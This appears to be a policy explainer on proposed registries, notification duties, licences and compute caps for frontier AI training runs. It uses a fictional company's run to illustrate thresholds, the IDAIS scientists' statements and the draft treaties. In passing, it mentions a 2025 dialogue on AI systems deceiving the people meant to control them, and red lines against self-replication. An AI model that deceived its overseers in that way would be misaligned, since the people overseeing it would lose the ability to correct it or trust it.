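# Proposals for an international registry of frontier AI training runs

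## What a registry of AI training runs would be

A registry of AI training runs is an official record of the large computations that produce advanced AI models. An entry would typically name the developer and give the size and date of the computation, along with any other details the registry's founders agreed on. Since 2023, scientists, policy researchers and treaty drafters have proposed that governments keep such records and that an international body hold or compare them. No such international registry exists as of December 2026. The proposals range from one sentence in a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists to draft treaties with articles on definitions, reporting and inspection.

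Existing registries are local, national or European. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a New York City list of the algorithms that city agencies use, a Chinese registry of algorithms that generate content or can sway public opinion, and an EU requirement to register AI systems in high-risk uses such as policing and education. It mentions a registry shared between nations only as a future possibility.

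### Training runs and how to measure them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. A training run is the computation that passes data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes pre-training, the long first stage on a huge body of data, and post-training, the later stages that adapt the model to particular tasks or ways of behaving.

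Researchers disagree about whether the later stages of training should count towards a run's size. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would leave them out, because post-training usually added only about 1 per cent to the total and other companies often repeat it on the same model. The preamble to the European Union's 2024 AI Act instead counts all the computation used to improve a model before release. The case for leaving post-training out has since weakened. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's research service also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, put post-training at about 20 per cent of the budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They also warn that developers may move to continuous training, with no clear start or end, which would make it hard to define what one entry covers in a registry built around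 single runs.

Compute is the amount of calculation that a run uses. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetical step such as one multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and each step up in the exponent means ten times as much: 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report, gives the formula from the EU's guidelines:

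C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the top speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the chips achieve on average. Suppose a fictional company, Merrow, plans to train a model on 30,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 100 days. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in a standard number format, and Merrow expects its chips to average 40 per cent of that speed. Multiplying the four values gives a total of about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP.

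Utilisation is the least certain part of this calculation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of 40 to 70 per cent for the largest models, but smaller developers can fall well below that. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives about 250,000 chip-hours and a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the chips' maximum. A filing with only a chip count and start and end dates could therefore leave total compute uncertain by a factor of about three. Developers can also estimate compute from the number of parameters and the amount of data, but Erben and colleagues note that the two methods' results can differ by a factor of two.

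FLOP, which measures the total computation in a training run, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip or group of chips. Heim and Koessler give the example of an older NVIDIA chip, the A100, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations per second.

Those figures show why the biggest runs need a compute cluster, a set of AI chips connected closely enough to work on one training run. A single H100 working at Merrow's rate would need about 8,200 years. Memory is also a constraint. Parts of a large model do not fit on one chip, so engineers have to split individual calculations across many chips, which then exchange results. According to Erben and colleagues, large runs typically take two to six months in data centres with tens of thousands of chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* already refers to hundreds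 of thousands.

Clusters contain different chips, so analysts compare them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of a single H100. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They reason that anything smaller is too slow to matter. At Merrow's rate, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the most their draft allows for any run.

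A threshold is the level above which a duty begins. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, which Merrow would do on the tenth day. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Merrow would only just exceed, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found figures from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

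Regulators use compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But the link between compute and capability is loose, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Heim and Koessler therefore treat a threshold as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, and would not use it alone to determine which safety measures a developer must take.

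### Registry, notification, licence and cap

Proposals often mix four instruments that impose very different requirements on companies. We can compare them by applying each to Merrow's run, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Under a **registry**, Merrow trains its model and gives a public office the facts about it. The office records them and has no decision to make. McKernon and colleagues propose this, with no licensing or mandatory standards. Their version requires registration before the model's release, so Merrow could finish training before it filed anything. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, would also make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and a developer that made deceptive disclosures would at least lose its registration. These sanctions bring a registry somewhat closer to licensing, because the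 office could take a model off the market by removing it from the register, even if it never judged whether the model was safe.

A **notification** is a notice that Merrow gives in advance, without having to wait for an answer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law requires providers to notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk. The AI Act sets the deadline at two weeks after the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold. To work out when a company would know this, Erben and colleagues trace the planning of a run. Three to twelve months ahead, Merrow would have a design concept and a rough idea of its computing capacity. It would have a reliable figure only once it had fixed the configuration and committed the chips, which they estimate happens between a few days and about four weeks before the start. A government that wants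 earlier notice would therefore have to accept a less certain figure.

A registry and a notification system work well together, and many proposals assume both. Notification can give warning of a training run, which a registry that companies fill in after training cannot do. The registry keeps the notices in order so that there is a history to consult.

If a **licence** is required, Merrow has to apply for permission and wait for a decision, and it may be refused. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how a government could introduce licensing gradually. Companies would first give notice of planned runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually regulators might require companies to get approval before starting a run, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological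 experiments.

Under a **cap**, runs above the limit are unlawful, and Merrow cannot apply for permission to exceed it. The company must cut its planned run to about a tenth of the size or drop it. AI would still improve under a cap because better data and algorithms would continue to raise the performance of models trained with the same compute, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

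One text can contain several of these instruments, so its reporting clause alone may not show what a signatory is accepting. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires no report for a run below 10^22 FLOP. The state must report a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it begins, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing. The draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Merrow's run would be a hundred times that limit.

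Supporters of registration give different accounts of where it leads. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Hadfield and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on McKernon's report, call registration a foundational step for licensing where policymakers see a need for it, and Belfield describes the full progression from notice to approval. A government that would accept registration but not limits on training has good reason to ask how the agreement's text allows duties to be added after it signs.

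### Filings and declarations

Records can reach an international body through filings or declarations, which differ in law. Companies submit filings about a model, run or cluster to a public authority, while states submit declarations to other states or an international body under an agreement.

On the direct route, Merrow would send its filing to the international body. On the indirect route, it would file with a national authority, the office in its own government that receives such reports, and the government would then prepare a declaration from the filings of all its companies. Scher and colleagues would require each state party to report the runs above the threshold, including those of every company within its jurisdiction. Belfield would have an international agency monitor how well national regimes work, which might not require the agency to hold every record itself.

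The choice affects who is responsible for an error. If Merrow's run is missing from a state's declaration, outsiders can't tell whether the company failed to file or the government left the run out. Direct filing by companies removes that ambiguity, but each state would still need a law requiring its companies to file with a foreign body. Only a state declaration could cover runs that a government carries out itself, for instance in a military laboratory, since no company would file them.

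### What a registry is for

The most basic argument for a registry is that it would let governments see what companies are building. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in 2023 that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose, and that companies could only guess at their rivals' work. Laws passed since then have given governments more information in some places. A registry would also identify who is responsible for each model, so an official who finds a problem would know whom to contact. McKernon and colleagues expect registry staff to acquire technical knowledge now found mostly in industry. They concede that the registry would hold commercially sensitive and possibly hazardous information, so the proposal depends on keeping it secure.

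A second purpose is early warning, which requires notice before the run. Governments often learn what a model can do only after training or release, by which time someone may have stolen or misused it. Advance notice of an unusually large run would give them weeks or months to prepare tests and staff. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that information from this stage may be of limited use in judging risk, because the model does not exist yet, and they recommend further submissions after training and when the model is final.

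The strongest argument for a registry in an international agreement is that it supplies a baseline for checking compliance. Suppose two states agree to report every run above 10^25 FLOP, and one detects a large data centre in the other working at full power for three months. That observation would not prove a violation by itself, but a list of declared runs would let the observer ask which entry accounts for the activity and whether its chips and dates fit the FLOP figure. For this purpose, Scher and colleagues would require their international body to share information on declared runs with the United States and China, which would also verify compliance independently. Such checks can expose an entry that understates a run, but they are much weaker against an undeclared run in an unknown cluster. For that case, Erben and colleagues turn to evidence from outside the filings, such as cloud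 providers' customer records, chip sales, satellite images and whistleblowers.

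## What scientists' joint statements ask for

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from AI and agree on a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened the first dialogue in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. It was intended partly to "inform intergovernmental processes", according to the organisers' announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Four more dialogues had taken place by June 2026, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), published by Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS.

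The three statements from 2023 and 2024 all call for registration of advanced AI. They differ on what governments should register, at what threshold, and what an international body should do. None describes an international registry, although the third mentions states declaring training runs.

### Oxford, October 2023

In the Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023) recommended "mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of models" once they pass "a certain capability threshold". The recommendation is listed under domestic regulation, so each government would run its own registration system. Registration is meant to give governments "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks".

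Because the statement names creation, sale and use, three companies might have to register the same model: Merrow, which trained it, a reseller, and a bank that runs it for its customers. The statement also covers open-source copies and derivatives. If Merrow published its model's parameters, anyone who downloaded and adapted them could have to register, even if the adaptation took very little compute. There is a good reason to include copies and derivatives, since a registry limited to original developers could not track an open model for long after its release. But including them could also produce an enormous number of entries, and the statement has no rule for limiting them.

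Timing is a harder problem because, before its run, Merrow could only predict whether the trained model would cross a capability threshold. The Oxford wording therefore suits registration during or after training better than advance notice. It also leaves regulators to decide which capabilities count and how to measure them.

Besides registration, the signatories wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also asked for "an international coordination process", but did not connect it to the registers.

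### Beijing, March 2024

The Beijing meeting concentrated on red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval or carrying out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. To help enforce these limits, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for immediate "domestic registration for AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds".

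This statement adds training runs and compute thresholds, which together make advance notice practical because Merrow can estimate its compute before it starts training. But the signatories gave no figure for the threshold and did not say whether Merrow would register the run, the finished model or both. They also dropped the reference to open-source copies and derivatives. A capability threshold could still cover an adapted copy of Merrow's model, but a compute threshold probably would not if regulators counted only the compute used to adapt it.

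The Beijing signatories wanted registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", as well as visibility. An office that only records facts has no such levers, so the phrase fits better with the ban on unregistered models that Hadfield and colleagues proposed. A government that signed up to the Beijing wording could be committing itself to more than record-keeping.

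### Market access and the audit of national rules

Under the Beijing statement, national regulators would first adopt "globally aligned requirements" that keep AI systems from crossing the red lines. An international audit would then judge whether each country's rules met the global standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. As worded, the audit would examine regulations, so it would not require anyone outside the country to hold Merrow's filings.

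If Merrow's home country had weak rules and failed the audit, other countries would close their markets to Merrow's model, even if the company itself had taken every precaution. Merrow and its domestic competitors would therefore have a commercial reason to ask their government for stricter rules. This incentive is the proposal's main attraction, since companies often ask governments for looser rules. Belfield's international agency would also assess national regimes, but the Beijing signatories added an explicit penalty for failing.

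It may not be enough, for several reasons. A country could pass an audit of its rules with an excellent law that its regulator never enforces. The penalty would have little effect on a military laboratory, which has no foreign customers, or on a company that gives its model away, since people abroad can download the parameters for free. Businesses in the countries that close their markets would also lose access to products they may want. If only some countries imposed the penalty, Merrow could sell in the others.

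The statement also leaves unclear whether auditors would check registration. The "global standards" in the market-access sentence refer back to requirements for preventing systems from crossing red lines, while registration appears earlier as a separate, immediate task. Registration could be read as part of the standards, but a treaty drafter who wants it included should say so explicitly. The statement also doesn't name an auditor or give a procedure for a country that disputes a bad result.

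### Venice, September 2024

Between the Beijing and Venice meetings, several IDAIS signatories also published a paper in *Science* that supports registration. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked regulators to require registration of key information about frontier systems and their data sets throughout the systems' life cycle. Merrow would then have to keep its entry up to date after release, a requirement the Oxford and Beijing statements don't mention.

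The Venice meeting was the first to propose a role for an international body in registration. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes a body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and "ensure states adopt and implement a minimal set" of preparedness measures. These include model registration, disclosure and tripwires (presumably warning signs that would trigger a response). The body would ensure that each state had a registration system, but the statement does not propose that the body receive the entries.

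The wording on registration now covers only models and has no threshold. Training runs come up later, in a passage where the signatories wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research on verifying claims made by developers and states. They suggested independent audits, software that keeps audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wrote that such methods may in future allow states to check one another's claims, including "declarations of significant training runs".

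That phrase is the closest the Venice signatories came to proposing an international record of training runs. They treated declarations as something states might one day make and others would then need to check. They did not ask states to make them, or say who would receive them or how large a run had to be to count as significant. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, took up verification between the United States and China in a 2026 paper.

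The tone also became more cautious. The signatories wanted registration immediately in Beijing, but in Venice they wrote that the international community "should consider setting up" the agreements that include it. They mentioned market access again as one example of a possible incentive, in a passage about safety cases, which are analyses meant to show that a system is safe. The later version is stronger in one respect, because the signatories wanted verification methods to help ensure that states apply their own rules.

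Under all three statements, Merrow would deal with its own government rather than an international body. None specifies a form, a deadline or a custodian for the records, so Merrow could not tell whether to list the 30,000 chips, whether to file before the first day of training or after the hundredth, or which office to write to. Such gaps are normal in documents of a page or two by people who have no power to legislate. Someone designing a registry can cite the statements in support of domestic registration but will have to look elsewhere for almost every practical detail.

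### Shanghai and London

The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive the people meant to control them. The summary by its organisers, IDAIS, lists three requests. Developers should have to provide assurance that their systems are safe by testing them before release and monitoring them afterwards. States should agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, lists the same three requests in its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025).

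Neither account mentions registration. This is only weak evidence that the signatories dropped it, because the organisers' summary of the Venice statement also omits model registration, even though the full text mentions it twice. Concordia AI found that much of the Shanghai statement repeated earlier ones. Still, the main requests were now about other subjects.

The London statement of April 2026 contains no request to register models or declare training runs. Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Large-Scale Harm to Society* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces the full English text. The signatories were concerned that criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups could use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary,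 a delay. A "legal compact" would make these thresholds binding, since the signatories did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

A threshold like this depends on information that a registry could supply. If Merrow's model approached the threshold, someone would have to tell the government in time for the tests. But the threshold is based on what a model can do shortly before release, so Merrow might have nothing to report until its hundred-day run ended. The London signatories also wanted public authorities to have early access to systems that could help people misuse biology. Neither measure would give another state a list of runs to compare with its own observations.

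| Statement | What governments would register | Trigger | International role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Creation, sale or use of models, including open-source copies and derivatives | Capability | A coordination process, with no stated link to registration |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Models and training runs | Compute or capability | An audit of national rules, with market access dependent on the result |
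| Venice, September 2024 | Models | None given | A body to ensure that states adopt registration; possible future checks on declared runs |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | No mention in the organisers' summary | No mention in the organisers' summary | A body to coordinate standards and verification for red lines |
| London, April 2026 | Nothing | Cyber capability, for testing and delayed release only | Cooperation between leading AI jurisdictions, with no new body |

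The requests may have changed because each meeting had its own theme. Nothing in the London statement withdraws what earlier signatories said about registration, but anyone who cites IDAIS in support of a registry is relying on texts from 2023 and 2024.

### Who signed, and what the statements count for

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists about 20 signatories for the Oxford statement, about 25 for the Beijing one, and just over 30 each for the Venice and Shanghai ones. Other published lists differ by a name or two. Signing was an individual choice. Tsinghua AIR reports that more than 20 experts attended the first meeting and only some of them signed.

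Bengio, Yao, Russell and Gillian Hadfield signed all four statements. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the Beijing statement and every later one. Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed the Venice statement, are two of the three people who proposed a national registry for the United States in 2023. Some of the support for registration in these statements therefore comes from people who had already argued for it, so the statements and the 2023 proposal are not fully independent.

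A few signatories work for companies that a registry of frontier models might cover. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese companies, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American company Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai, and a co-founder of the Chinese company Stepfun signed in Shanghai. Their signatures show that some people inside the industry accept the idea, but do not commit their companies to filing anything. No signatory from the first four meetings lists OpenAI or Google as an employer.

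People from public bodies also signed. Karine Perset of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, signed in Oxford. A senior manager at Singapore's digital regulator and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice. Two experts from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises on policy and helps to set standards, signed in Shanghai.

IDAIS has no member states, and its statements do not legally bind any government or company. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, marks the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements as "enacted". This can only mean that IDAIS issued them, but it could mislead someone looking for precedents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) more accurately describes IDAIS as part of academia's contribution, a way for experts to build scientific consensus and argue for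 international standards.

The dialogues give their participants access to officials. After the Beijing discussions, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who, according to the organisers, "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers have an interest in reporting a warm reception, and officials who are enthusiastic about red lines may not support registering training runs. In Venice, policymakers joined on the second day, and in Shanghai the scientists again met senior Chinese officials, as well as company executives. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, cites the first two statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

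It is much harder to show that a government has taken up the wording on registration. Some laws resemble it, but their timing gives little reason to think the statements inspired them. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included a reporting threshold, in the same week that the Oxford signatories published their text. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act's compute threshold by the end of 2023, about three months before the Beijing meeting.

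China is the more interesting case because many of the signatories work there and its officials heard the proposals in person. It already had a registry of algorithms that generate content. In July 2025, sixteen months after the Beijing statement, the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety provisions includes risk assessments, shared platforms for safety tests and a global framework for sharing information about threats, but no register of models or training runs. The plan appeared under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, so even a clause on registration would have been weak evidence of official policy. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Official media said its three aims were cooperation on innovation, narrower gaps between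 countries and better coordinated governance.

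## Proposals for national registries

Gillian Hadfield, who signed the first four IDAIS statements, co-wrote the two most detailed designs for a national registry. The first, from 2023, is a short commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The second, from 2024, is a long report on the decisions a registry office would face. Most international proposals assume that such national registries exist, so any gaps in them would carry over into an international registry.

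### The 2023 proposal

Hadfield and colleagues would set the threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They would define it by capabilities and size, measured in parameters or training compute, but gave no figure. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains that the threshold marks the limit of the government's knowledge of AI, not the point at which models become dangerous. It would presumably rise as officials learned more, which partly answers the complaint that fixed thresholds go out of date.

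In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first. Commerce handles export controls and technology standards, and Homeland Security is responsible for critical infrastructure. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or data files. The government would have to keep these descriptions confidential. The draft EU AI Act of the time would instead have put details of such models in a public database.

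Hadfield and colleagues argue that registration would help separate responsible companies from suspect ones. They expect most developers to comply, so law enforcement could look more closely at any that didn't. This works only if officials have another way to find companies that don't register. Failure to register is also weak evidence of bad intent. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues cite a study of American clinical trials, whose sponsors must report results to a federal database. Almost 55 per cent of the sampled trials had broken the reporting rules, despite possible fines of thousands of dollars a day, and officials had avoided punishing anyone.

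The argument about timing is stronger. Leading scientists disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a government that waits for them to agree may have little information when it has to act. Running a registry would give the government information and train its staff in the meantime, without requiring anyone to write safety standards. Hadfield and colleagues leave open whether disclosure and audits would then be enough or governments would need new kinds of regulation. They thought existing American laws might allow some progress, but Hadfield wrote in 2026 that the United States still had no registration regime specific to AI.

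### Which models qualify, and when developers file

McKernon and colleagues chose example thresholds that would exclude every model released before 2024 but catch the next generation. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word);
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning those the model uses at any one time;
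- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field or tests showed that it made dangerous work in that field easier.

The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cybersecurity, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

Merrow's model, at 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, would narrowly qualify on compute. McKernon and colleagues would accept a reported figure within 10 per cent of an independent assessment, so Merrow could report 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP and fall below the threshold without breaking the accuracy rule. A registry needs a rule for cases where the permitted error spans the threshold.

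Highly capable models can also fall well below 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think its compute was almost certainly below 10^26. McKernon and colleagues expected to revise their figures and eventually to add capability tests, which they considered too unreliable in 2024.

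Developers could wait to file until just before release, when they know the final compute total and have test results. They would also not have to register experiments they never release.

### What an entry contains

An entry would identify the developer and give contact details, including an emergency contact. It would state how openly the developer had released the model, the model's total and active parameters, and the total compute used to train it, including post-training. Developers would report the amount and types of training data but not the sources, and would outline the model's architecture without enough detail for a competitor to copy it. They would also describe the model's uses, its security, how they monitor it after release, and the results of any tests they had already run. They would give the total speed of the clusters used and name any cloud provider. McKernon and colleagues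 recommend less strongly that developers also report the number and type of chips. They would not ask for detailed hardware information, such as the locations of data centres, because a leak could help someone planning sabotage or espionage.

The proposal's caution about data security seems reasonable. It cites a 2015 breach in which hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. Only approved officials would have access to the registry, although anyone could use a public search page to check whether a developer had registered a particular model.

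Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, covering current work and plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly filing would put constant pressure on companies and reveal little more about safety. Their comparison overlooks the value of the six-month plans, which would have given the government advance notice of training runs.

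To reduce paperwork further, a company could group related models into a family and file full details only for the most capable. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by 20 per cent in compute, data or size. For smaller changes, the company would report only the new version's name. Read literally, this rule would allow a company to increase compute by 15 per cent three times, for a total rise of 52 per cent, without having to file a new full entry. The change might show up in the half-yearly update, but it would be safer to measure the 20 per cent from the last version with a full entry. All models in a family would have to meet the requirements that apply to its most capable member, so companies would have a reason not to put all their models in one family.

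### Enforcement and comparisons with other industries

Business customers would do much of the enforcement. If a bank wanted to use Merrow's model, it would have to check the registration first, much as American employers have to check that a new employee may work in the country. McKernon and colleagues propose fining customers that fail to check. They would also have developers that broke the rules pay either a daily fine or a share of annual turnover, so that the penalty would matter to a large company without ruining a small one. They don't propose a percentage, but note that EU data protection law allows up to 4 per cent.

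The customer check also covers foreign developers, who would have to register to sell to businesses in the country. It would not affect a model that has no customers.

McKernon and colleagues compare their design with registries that governments already run, several of which are considerably stricter:

| Existing registry | What it shares with the 2024 design | Where it is stricter |
|---|---|---|
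| Medicines (United States) | One entry can cover similar products; the public can look up basic facts | Companies register new drugs before clinical trials |
| Chemicals (European Union) | Manufacturing details stay confidential | Suppliers submit detailed safety data, and the most worrying substances need authorisation |
| Dangerous pathogens and toxins (United States) | Laboratories describe their security measures | Officials inspect laboratories and check the backgrounds of key staff |
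| Pesticides (United States) | Companies state the intended use | Companies register before manufacture begins |

These comparisons show that registration is ordinarily compulsory for hazardous products. They give less support to filing at release, since makers of drugs and pesticides must register much earlier.

### Objections and replies

Guha and colleagues, who include Cuéllar from the 2023 proposal, warn that heavy registration requirements would favour large companies. An office could also receive more entries than it could check, even if it registered only a small fraction of the models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which hosted more than 120,000 when they wrote.

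McKernon and colleagues reply that developers would mostly report information they already have, and that only a handful of companies could build frontier models. This is convincing for the 10^26 threshold, because a company that can pay for such a run can also pay for the reporting. It is less convincing for the high-risk fields, where the threshold is 10^23 FLOP. At Merrow's rate, 64 H100s would reach that in about six and a half weeks, so a small company or a well-funded university group could cross it. Governments may still want to know about a biology model of that size, but its developer may not have compliance staff.

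In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that controls on developing AI would concentrate power in the few companies with full access to the best models. Howard would instead regulate how people use AI and require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure. Howard mainly criticizes licensing, so a registry that lets anyone openly release a model after filing a form would avoid much of the criticism. But Guha and colleagues say that outside researchers learn a great deal from open models, so a registry that discouraged their release could leave the government knowing less.

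McKernon and colleagues would record how open each model is and let governments decide whether open models need heavier or lighter rules. They lean towards heavier rules, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that others have downloaded. The registry's office could remove Merrow's open model from the list, and business customers would have to stop using it, but downloaded copies would still work. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs a downloaded model internally should have to check its registration. Hadfield thought open models were still too small to count as frontier models, but the same article mentions increasingly powerful open models such as DeepSeek.

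The replies on licensing are weaker. McKernon and colleagues deny wanting a route to excessive regulation, but they list measures that their registry could support later, including licences, compulsory off-switches and limits on who may use powerful models. Hadfield describes suspending a registration as an "off-switch" if serious risks come to light. Merrow could therefore lose the right to sell its model even if its filing was complete and honest. Guha and colleagues note that the line between registration and licensing is often blurred in practice, and American pesticide "registration" already involves an approval decision. A law could keep the two separate by limiting suspension to false or missing filings. If legislators also want a power to suspend registrations on safety grounds, they should set it out separately, with criteria for its use and a right of appeal.

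The most serious objection is that the registry would not cover models before their release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how frontier companies first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months. Employees increasingly use them for AI research, and according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), there is no standard procedure for reporting on this. If Merrow finished its run and spent three months using the model to design a successor, the registry would have no entry for either model during that time. If Merrow never released the first model, it would never have to file for it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this kind of gap to product law, which assumes that risk comes from outside use and that duties begin when a product reaches the market.

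McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could cause harm before release, for instance if someone stole it or its developer lost control of it during testing. They would still start oversight at release, because release exposes the model to many more people and earlier oversight would need much more staff and cooperation from companies. In the long term, they want governments to have visibility into development too. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training. They would apply the rules to large developers as companies, so that coverage wouldn't depend on any one model.

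Adding advance notification to the registry would also narrow the gap, since an official would know from even a rough estimate of 10^26 FLOP that a very large run was about to start.

### Sharing entries with other governments

The 2023 proposal includes no way for governments to share registry entries with each other. Hadfield and colleagues recommend that countries in general create registries, but the confidentiality they propose would probably prevent sharing unless the law made an exception.

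McKernon and colleagues want countries to ask for similar information so that a company can register in several places with little extra work. They suggest that countries could also recognise each other's registrations, and might eventually adopt a single international registry. They would like governments to share information, particularly in an emergency, but don't specify which parts of an entry or under what conditions. Mutual recognition could leave governments with less information. If Merrow's registration at home were valid abroad, a foreign government might let its businesses use the model without receiving the entry.

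To supply an international registry, a national office would need facts about the training run and legal authority to send specified information abroad. Under the 2024 design, Merrow would report its total compute and a cluster speed of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Another government could work out that the run took at least 40 days, but not when or where it happened, so it couldn't match the entry to a data centre it had been watching. Adding dates and locations would solve that, but it would make the worry about sabotage and espionage more serious if a rival state could read the entry.

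An international registry would also have to cover different models from the national ones. Both national designs focus on models that companies release or sell in a country, wherever they trained them, while a state declaring training runs has to report the runs within its own jurisdiction. If Merrow sold its model in five countries that didn't recognize each other's registrations, the model would appear in five registries, and an international body would need a common identifier to avoid counting one run five times. A model that Merrow kept for its own use might not appear in any national registry.

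## What the draft treaties say about declaring training runs

Several researchers have drafted treaties that would make each government accountable for all AI training in its territory, including military runs and the training of unreleased models. Most of these drafts would prohibit Merrow's run of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP outright, so a smaller run better illustrates their reporting rules. Suppose Merrow also plans to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about two weeks.

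### A compute cap and an inventory of hardware

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft written with Akash Wasil, would have states ban all AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, whether civilian or military. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow national safety rules, such as requirements for information security and outside audits.

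Merrow's smaller run falls between the two thresholds, so its government would have to regulate it. But apart from a general promise to share information in good faith, the government would have no duty to tell anyone abroad about the run. Article V requires states to report the location and size of "large concentrations" of advanced AI hardware to international authorities. This inventory would show where someone could carry out a large run, but not who had done so or when.

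The article leaves out most of what a state would need to comply. It gives no number of chips for a "large concentration", so Merrow's government could not tell whether 1,000 H100s qualify. The authorities do not exist yet, because Article VI only commits states to negotiate over an agency. There is no rule on who may read the inventory and no set penalty for omissions. Two states in dispute would have to consult each other.

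The treaty's definition of FLOP would also cause trouble because it counts only 32-bit operations. Chips can do arithmetic in number formats of different lengths, and shorter formats are faster. The speed used for Merrow's H100s is for a 16-bit format, so under a literal reading of the treaty, Merrow's run would contain hardly any FLOP.

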